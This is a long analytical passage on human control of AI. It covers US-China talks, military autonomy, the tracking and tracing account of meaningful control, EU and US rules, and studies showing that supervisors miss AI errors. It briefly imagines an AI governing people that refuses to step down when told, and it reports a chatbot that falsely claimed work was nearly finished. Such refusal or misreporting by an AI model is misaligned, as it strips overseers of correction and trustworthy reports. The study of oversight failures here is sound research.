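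The US government is willing to slow AI development in China. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Washington therefore believes that a state can influence the pace of AI by controlling hardware, but it objects to slowing its own development. That position is coherent for a country that thinks it is winning and that the main danger is losing, but it would be a poor one if the main danger came from the technology itself, since an American superintelligence that nobody could control would be no better than a Chinese one.

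The strength of the argument from lost lives depends on what people want to slow. The argument is strong against a general freeze, which would hold up tools that already help doctors. Against a ban on superintelligence alone, it holds only if narrower systems couldn't find most of the same cures, and nobody knows whether they could.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said they had already agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. He also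 said that neither side should have any illusions about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. It isn't clear whether officials also held a formal round of the dialogue. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over AI chips. In it, George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, says the two governments will make progress more easily on farm products than on AI.

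A warning channel doesn't restrict what either country builds, but it may still be a sensible place to begin. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty to limit long-range missiles nine years later. By then, each could count the other's launch sites by satellite. The United States and China have no equally good way to check what is happening in each other's AI laboratories, and they may have less than nine years to reach an agreement if developers are right about how fast they are moving.

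The most concrete result from Shenzhen concerns the military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted by Rediff. The Chinese news agency Xinhua more loosely reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and make sure that AI "remains under human control".

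This promise counts as steering because it limits which decisions people may hand over to machines, even though it doesn't change the pace of development. But it does badly on both of the questions that separated the ozone case from the anthrax case. A drone that doesn't have to wait for an officer can shoot first, so an army could gain a lot by breaking the promise. And an observer who watches the drone fire can't tell whether anyone approved the shot, because the difference may be one setting in its software. The promise also calls only for people to be "involved", so an officer could approve forty targets a minute without looking at any of them and still comply.

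## What makes human control meaningful?

An officer who approves forty targets a minute takes part in forty decisions without controlling any of them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons saw this problem early, and the phrase *meaningful human control* comes from their attempts to describe what the officer lacks.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further approval. The operator may not know which target it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 began arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over each individual attack. It thought that machines should not use force without any human control, and that some forms of human control are worthless. Someone who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer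 prompt, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the weapon.

Many governments that were reluctant to support a ban liked this idea. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) suggest some reasons in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*. The phrase let armies keep some autonomous functions as long as people controlled them, and diplomats could discuss it without technical training or an agreed definition of "autonomy". It probably also helped that each government could decide for itself what "meaningful" meant. Researchers have since applied the phrase to self-driving cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and hiring software, which can also leave a responsibility gap when they cause harm.

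### From free will to machines

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential account of what makes human control meaningful. It starts from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their actions. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argued that responsibility requires *guidance control*, which has two parts.

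Guidance control requires the process behind an action to respond to reasons, so that a person with a strong reason to act differently would usually recognise it and act on it. A man with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger collapse outside his window and know that he should help, but he lacks guidance control if his fear keeps him indoors anyway. The process must also be the person's own, which requires her to accept that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. A brainwashed man lacks guidance control even if he responds to reasons, because those reasons are somebody else's.

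A process can be your own even if part of it happens outside your head. If you settle an important question by tossing a coin, you are still responsible for the decision, because you knew what you were relying on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. They turn the two parts of guidance control into two conditions that a system must meet, *tracking* and *tracing*.

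A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which you know something only if you would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. A good record is therefore not enough, because the system's output must also change when the reasons or facts change. Their example is a program that could tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

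The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control her car when it crashes, but we can trace her responsibility back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving. With a machine, we may trace responsibility to someone other than the user, such as an engineer who finished her work years earlier.

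### A bed in intensive care

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and uses software to rank the patients who need it. The hospital's ethics committee has decided that the bed should go to the patient whose chance of survival it would raise the most. One patient, a woman, has an 80% chance of surviving in intensive care and a 70% chance on an ordinary ward. Another, a man, has a 55% chance in intensive care and a 15% chance on the ward. The bed would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points and his by 40, so the software ranks him first.

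This system meets both conditions. If a new drug raised the man's chances on the ward to 50%, the bed would improve them by only 5 percentage points, and the software would rank the woman first. If the committee changed its policy, the engineers would change the ranking to match. The head of the unit has studied the software's error rates and knows that families will hold her responsible for using it.

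Now suppose an update makes the software rank patients by their chance of surviving in intensive care, so the woman, whose chance is 80%, comes first. The head of the unit notices and objects, but the old version no longer runs and a repair will take a month. She keeps using the software and accepts responsibility for doing so. The system still meets the tracing condition, but it fails the tracking condition because the ranking no longer follows the hospital's reasons.

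In 2015, Rich Caruana and his colleagues described a program for predicting deaths from pneumonia that had learned to rate patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the program to decide who needed a bed, it might have denied them the treatment that kept them alive.

Tracing can also fail by itself. Suppose the software ranks patients exactly as the committee wants, and the committee can change the policy through a simple menu. But the hospital acquired the software in a merger, and the company that wrote it has closed. The doctors think the IT department tested it, and the IT department thinks the doctors did, so nobody knows the software's limits or expects to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap in the military, where programmers may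 know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate what the weapon can do.

An approval button would fix neither fault. If the doctor on duty has only a list of names and ten seconds to approve it, he will press the button whatever order the names are in, so his approval doesn't make the ranking respond to any reason it would otherwise miss. He also doesn't understand what the software can do, so nobody can trace a bad decision to his understanding of it. With the patients' notes, ten minutes and permission to reorder the list, he might account for what the ranking misses.

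Tracking resembles alignment, since an aligned system also does what people intend. Tracing also requires someone who understands the system, though not necessarily every step of its reasoning. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without knowing exactly how it works, because they know its effects and dangers. A superintelligence would be much harder to trace to anyone, because nobody could say with confidence what it might do.

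### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing define what an engineer should achieve but not how to achieve it. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that engineers can build into a system and the organisation around it.

The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain*, meaning the range of situations in which it can and should work. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a self-driving car can operate, and this property adds moral limits. The hospital might restrict its software to adults because its predictions for children are poor. It might also forbid the software to use patients' postcodes, even if they improved the predictions, because that would penalise people from poor districts.

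People and software also need compatible *representations* of the task and of each other's limits. If the doctors think "benefit" means extra years of life but the software calculates the chance of leaving hospital alive, the doctors will misread its ranking.

The third property concerns *ability, authority and responsibility*. People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. In one of the paper's examples, a manager has the authority to decide whom to hire but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. Without assessing the candidates herself, she can't use that authority well.

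Finally, there should be *explicit links* between human decisions and the system's actions. A person who sets a cut-off score should know that she will answer for its effects, and an investigator should be able to trace a harmful result back to the decisions that led to it. In practice, this requires good records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may demand more than the original tracing condition, which could hold even if nobody could find the responsible person.

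Engineers, philosophers and designers developed these properties by brainstorming, and illustrated them with an imaginary car and an imaginary hiring system. The properties are a sensible checklist, but the paper doesn't test whether systems that have them do less harm. It also acknowledges that the moral limits will stay unclear because people disagree about morality, and that someone will have to judge when to depart from those limits.

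### Whose reasons count?

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but doesn't specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the answer depends on the case. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow traffic law and perhaps some unwritten customs of the road, rather than one driver's peculiar reading of the rules.

In the hospital, the company that designed the software may want the fewest complaints, while a doctor wants the bed for her own patient and the public wants the most survivors. The software can't serve all of them, so someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant before anyone can check whether the system tracks them. The condition can therefore only show whether the system serves the aims that prevailed, and can't settle a dispute about what those aims should be.

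Meaningful human control can serve terrible aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because it does what she wants and a court would know whom to convict. They regard meaningful control as necessary for an acceptable system, but not sufficient.

The word "reason" is also ambiguous, since it can mean what motivates a person or what really counts in favour of an action. A doctor who wants to give the bed to her golf partner has a motive but not a good reason. Guidance control must involve responding to good reasons, because an addict who can't stop responds to his craving and still lacks control. If tracking is to support responsibility in the same way, it should also be about good reasons.

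But good reasons often don't belong to anyone in particular. On a utilitarian view, the fact that a bed would save a man's life is as much a reason for the engineer or the taxpayer as it is for the doctor. Knowing that the software responds to this reason doesn't tell us which of them should be held responsible for what the software does. The tracing condition then has to identify that person without help from tracking.

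### Control when nobody can intervene

A system can be under human control in this sense without anyone operating it directly. An airbag inflates in about a twentieth of a second, too fast for a driver to approve it first. Its engineers decided when it should inflate, tested it and can answer for it, which meets both conditions.

Applying this to weapons is more controversial. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, argues that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders who follow NATO's procedures for choosing and approving targets stay in control even if nobody is involved when the weapon fires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle but doubt that today's commanders know enough to make the judgements required, which following a procedure can't ensure. Before a launch, a general would have to judge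 how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether the enemy could hack it and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

Airbags are an easy case because they do one thing and finish at once. A drone that searches a valley for ten hours might still be looking for targets after a ceasefire. If nobody can recall it, it will track its commander's reasons only if its designers foresaw that those reasons might change and gave it a way to detect the change. The longer a system runs and the more varied its surroundings, the harder it is to meet the tracking condition without letting people intervene.

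The ambiguity about reasons would become dangerous if an AI governed people. An AI that responded to what people wanted would step down when they told it to, but one that responded only to good reasons might refuse because it judged theirs to be bad. Its designers could still say that it met the tracking condition, though Pettit would call that domination. Such an AI would therefore have to obey an order to give back power even when it thought the order was a mistake, whatever reasons it followed in its other decisions.

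### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can absorb blame in a similar way. When an automated system fails, the public blames the nearest person, who may have had little power over what happened, and the system and its makers escape criticism.

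One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators made serious mistakes, but confusing instruments and poor training made them much more likely.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to avoid this unfairness by tracing responsibility beyond the operator. If a cockpit prevents a pilot from doing her duty and she couldn't have discovered this beforehand, its designers may be responsible. They add that designers must make it reasonably easy for users to check a system before relying on it.

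But the tracing condition needs only one person who is "in the position to understand", and a hospital could try to create one by giving the doctor on duty a 900-page manual and half a day's training, then asking her to sign a form accepting responsibility. The rule about ability and authority gives better protection, because the hospital would have to give the doctor enough time to judge the ranking and the right to change it before making her responsible. Otherwise, the director who bought the software should accept responsibility.

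### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most detailed of the legal standards. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including software that ranks emergency patients for treatment, but the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it would have revealed an error. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose supervisors who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

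These rules cover much of what tracing needs, and they would exclude a supervisor who can only press "approve". But they mostly concern what supervisors can do. A hospital might comply by appointing a well-trained doctor who could overrule the software but never did. Article 14 also doesn't specify how much time she needs, how well she must understand the system or whose reasons the system should follow. The article is more specific about identifying people at a distance from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

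The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by other safety laws.

The US Department of Defense uses a looser standard for weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war. It also calls for realistic testing, training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review certain weapons before the military develops or fields them.

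The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In 2018 the United States explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement doesn't require manual control. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets. This fits Roorda's view of control, and the testing and training could help commanders meet the tracing condition. But an outsider can't use the word "appropriate" to show that a particular commander exercised too little judgement.

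Governments have spent more than a decade discussing an international standard under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. In early September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible set of rules. Their text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said it also requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

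That requirement resembles half of the tracing condition. But Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. It also dropped references to design and development, so it contains less about the engineers to whom a failure might be traced.

The governments that accepted this text don't agree on what it requires of an officer. The United States had wanted flexibility over human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Russia told the September meeting that each state should decide what form control takes. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes how the chair had moved the clause on human judgement and control in January from the section on existing law to the section on duties specific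 to these weapons. Turkey nevertheless said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the final wording creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

On 21 November, the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted that governments hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Because the members decide by consensus, any one of them can block a treaty.

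The AI Act and the US directive both depend on trained people noticing when the machine is wrong. Neither sets a minimum time for a human decision or specifies how to detect that a supervisor has stopped paying attention.

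## Do people who supervise AI catch its mistakes?

Hundreds of experiments offer evidence on whether people notice a machine's mistakes. Typically, researchers give someone a task and an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, then let that person make the final decision. People catch some of the errors, but they also reject good advice, so adding a supervisor can make the results worse than the machine's own.

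### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The review compared results across different tasks using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI, whichever did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

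The second average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse (*g* = −0.54).

One group of researchers tested a task that people did better than the AI and one that they did worse, using the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When they judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone, barely better than chance, and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

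Some arithmetic shows why a supervisor's job gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The supervisor corrects a share *d* of its errors, but she also replaces a share *f* of its correct answers with wrong ones. She raises accuracy only if

*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a supervisor corrects half its errors but spoils 5% of its correct answers. In every 100 answers, she fixes 5 and ruins 4.5, so accuracy rises slightly, to 90.5%. If the AI improves to 99% and her rates stay the same, she fixes 0.5 answers in 100 and ruins almost 5, so accuracy drops to 94.55%. To improve accuracy, she would now have to spoil fewer than about one in 200 correct answers.

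Accuracy counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed error, so it isn't always the right measure. If a false alarm takes up ten minutes of a doctor's time and a missed tumour kills a patient, a supervisor who raises many false alarms may still be worth having. But she has to be able to investigate her doubts, not just replace the AI's answer with her own.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second result comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself.

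AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new review, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Even if they had found no mistakes in such a small sample, the agents could have been getting nearly one paper in ten wrong. A second AI, from a different model family, largely agreed with the first, and so did the 2024 review, which makes a gross error less likely.

### Accepting a wrong answer

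Automation bias, or trusting a machine instead of checking it, is older than modern AI. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to fly a simulated aircraft and watch for certain events. Students with only ordinary instruments noticed 97% of them. Students with the same instruments plus an automated monitor noticed only 59% of the events the monitor failed to report.

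Training doesn't remove the problem. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Those who received only correct suggestions scored 85% on average, compared with 73% for those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

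Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people worked on seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

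About two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation each time. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when it was wrong they followed it about 80% of the time. Participants without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Participants with a chatbot were also more confident than those without one, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

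The 80% figure exaggerates how often the chatbot misled people. It gave the wrong answer people tend to reach on their own, so some who followed it would have made the same mistake without it. The fall from 46% to 32% is better evidence of harm. If we average the results for good and bad advice, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw says that using AI isn't irrational and that what matters is knowing when it is helping you think.

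*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that people who felt AI had made them more capable became more careful after it failed them. One participant, a business owner, relied on a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and went on using the chatbot. The study followed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who already used chatbots every day, so it didn't include anyone who had given up on AI after a bad experience.

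### Losing the ability to check

A supervisor who relies on AI may also become worse at the work she is supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites combined results from 20 randomised trials showing that AI raised the share of examinations that find an adenoma by about eight percentage points.

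Budzyń's team studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after their clinics had introduced it. Four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

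The later patients were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they hadn't randomly assigned doctors to get used to AI, so some other change that winter may have caused it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. This is only mildly reassuring, because doctors find so few that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

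Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience also seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to a machine prompting them. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". If the cause is reduced attention, a clinic might reverse the drop fairly quickly. A trainee who has only worked with AI could have a more lasting problem, because she may never learn to search without it.

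A 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, which it called an early signal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since examined the question in a prospective trial that includes doctors with different levels of experience.

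### When mistakes become rare

Suppose the pharmacy chain that replaced Ana with software keeps one pharmacist to check the prescriptions the software prepares. The software gets 1% of them wrong, or ten in every 1,000. She catches 60% of these errors, so four reach patients.

A new version of the software then makes only one error in 1,000. If the pharmacist stayed as careful as before, an average of 0.4 errors per 1,000 would reach patients. But at 100 prescriptions a day, she used to come across about one error a day, and now she comes across one every two weeks.

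People often miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task resembling airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments suggested that when tools were rare, volunteers could still see them about as well but were more willing to decide that nothing was there.

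This readiness is partly reasonable. Suppose the pharmacist also questions 2% of the correct prescriptions. With the old software, she raised about 26 queries per 1,000 prescriptions, and six of them were justified. With the new software, she raises about 21, and on average fewer than one is justified. Each query means a phone call to a busy doctor, who almost always says the prescription is fine. Someone whose objections are wrong 97% of the time will probably start objecting less.

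If her catch rate falls to 30%, an average of 0.7 errors per 1,000 prescriptions will reach patients. That is still far fewer than four, so patients are safer with the better software, even if the pharmacist is bored. But she now stops only 0.3 errors per 1,000 instead of six, and she would protect patients less if the software changed. If an update confused two drugs with similar names and made 5% of prescriptions wrong, she would at first miss 35 errors in the next 1,000 prescriptions, compared with 20 at her old catch rate.

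### More work than anyone can read

Software companies already have more AI output than their staff can check. Programmers normally submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

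By April 2026, active developers were each writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company also had more developers, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high, while the number of human reviewers was only 1.5 times as high. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work and were reviewing about 84% of pull requests by the end.

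These percentages understate the growth in code that no person commented on, because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 39 got a written comment from a person and 61 didn't. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, of which about 65 got a comment and 245 didn't. The number without a comment had quadrupled, even though reviewers were commenting on more pull requests than before.

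Yet the usual measures of quality barely changed. The company merged 91% of pull requests at first and 85% later, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same part of the code than with a new feature.

A steady merge rate is evidence of almost nothing about how well people review, since a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will have a high merge rate. The revert rate is more useful because it depends on what happens after the merge. If thinner review had suddenly let much more broken code into the product, engineers would probably have had to undo more of it. But the revert rate doesn't count faults that nobody has noticed, faults that engineers patch instead of undoing, or code that works today but will be hard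 to change in two years.

The revert rate can also stay flat while reviewers get much worse at catching faults. Suppose that, before AI, ten changes in every 100 had a serious fault and reviewers caught six of them, so four got through. Then AI tools cut the number of faulty changes to five, but hurried reviewers catch only one, so four still get through. The revert rate stays the same, although reviewers now catch 20% of faults instead of 60%. If a later AI model brings the number of faulty changes back up to ten and reviewers still catch 20%, eight will get through. A company therefore needs to measure the share of faults its reviewers catch, as well as the revert rate.

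It isn't clear how typical this company is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a small number of very productive people account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined.

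Studies of open-source projects differ on how often people review code changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests (proposed code changes) that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project reviewed almost everything it merged. Part of the difference may be that the second study first calculated a rate for each project, so that a few enormous ones wouldn't dominate the result.

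AI agents' changes tend to merge faster than people's in open-source projects, but this isn't clear evidence of careless review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the work of four of the five agents it studied attracted more comments than human work did. Agents' changes may also merge faster partly because agents are given easier tasks.

### Policies that assume people can do this

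In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some ban fully automated decisions, while others require that officials be able to overrule the software or that their involvement be meaningful. Green concluded that, according to most of the evidence, people lack the abilities these policies rely on. He also thought the policies could do harm by making flawed systems look safe and letting the agencies that bought them blame the officials who were supposed to catch the errors.

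Experiments since then mostly support the first of these conclusions, but Green's criticism is too broad for tasks that people still do better than the machine. For example, a botanist who checks a mediocre app's plant identifications may well improve them. The EU's AI Act, which came later, does not specify what share of errors supervisors must catch.

Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm. For the pharmacy chain, this would mean testing the pharmacist and the software together on prescriptions with known errors. If the pair did no better than the software alone, the chain couldn't cite her presence as a safeguard. This is more demanding than requiring a supervisor, but it would reveal a useless check before patients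 relied on it.

### What helps, and how much

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also accepted more of its correct advice, so they weren't simply becoming suspicious of everything. But they still followed most of the wrong advice, and few real supervisors learn within seconds whether they made the right decision.

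Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar ways of forcing people to think made them rely less on the AI's wrong advice. Participants least liked the designs that worked best. The next year, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested answering first with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong.

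With a good AI, it may not matter much whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, American clinicians scored 82% when they made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and 85% when the AI went first, compared with 75% using ordinary reference tools. Answering first protects people from a bad adviser, but they also miss some good advice. It also gives an employer a record of how well its staff do unaided, which would show whether they are losing their skills.

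Planting errors directly addresses the problem that real ones are rare. Airport scanners occasionally add a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was fake. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people catch more targets later, when targets were rare.

The pharmacy chain could slip 40 false prescriptions into every 1,000 real ones, as long as somebody removed any that the pharmacist missed. She would then see an error in about one prescription in 20 instead of one in 100. If she caught 24 of the 40, the chain could estimate her catch rate at 60%, although with only 40 planted errors the true rate might be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The method's main weakness is that people can only plant the kinds of errors they have thought of, and an AI may make others.

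In the 2024 review, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answer, but in the 2026 review, people gained more from AI that gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether the explanations caused the larger gain, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The gain is also measured against how well people do alone, so it doesn't show whether explanations help them catch the AI's errors.

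The most important thing about an explanation is probably what it lets people check. In experiments published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. A line drawn through the maze does this, because you can see at once whether it crosses a wall. A confident paragraph about why an AI chose a drug may only make a wrong choice more convincing.

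Selective review, in which people check some cases more closely than others, has the most impressive results. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, which included more than 105,000 women, an AI scored the scans of half of them for risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and required 44% fewer readings.

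In 2026 the researchers reported the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 among women screened with AI and 1.76 among those screened without it. These include cancers the radiologists had missed, so the lighter workload doesn't seem to have let more through. This is much stronger evidence than a revert rate, because it counts misses directly. But the radiologists could also see marks the AI had put on suspicious areas, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from concentrating their attention on risky scans.

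Software teams already seem to focus their review of AI agents' work on the riskier changes. In projects that merge some work unreviewed, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went through without review, but only 25% of their bug fixes. This approach works only if teams know where the dangerous mistakes are. Bad tests can let bad code pass later, so leaving them unreviewed may be less safe than it seems.

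### Judging a machine that knows more

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who are about as able as the AI, or who could find the right answer with more time. This is hard to avoid, because experimenters need to know the right answer to count the errors people miss. So the experiments are least informative about the case that matters most for human control, where the AI is far more able than its supervisor.

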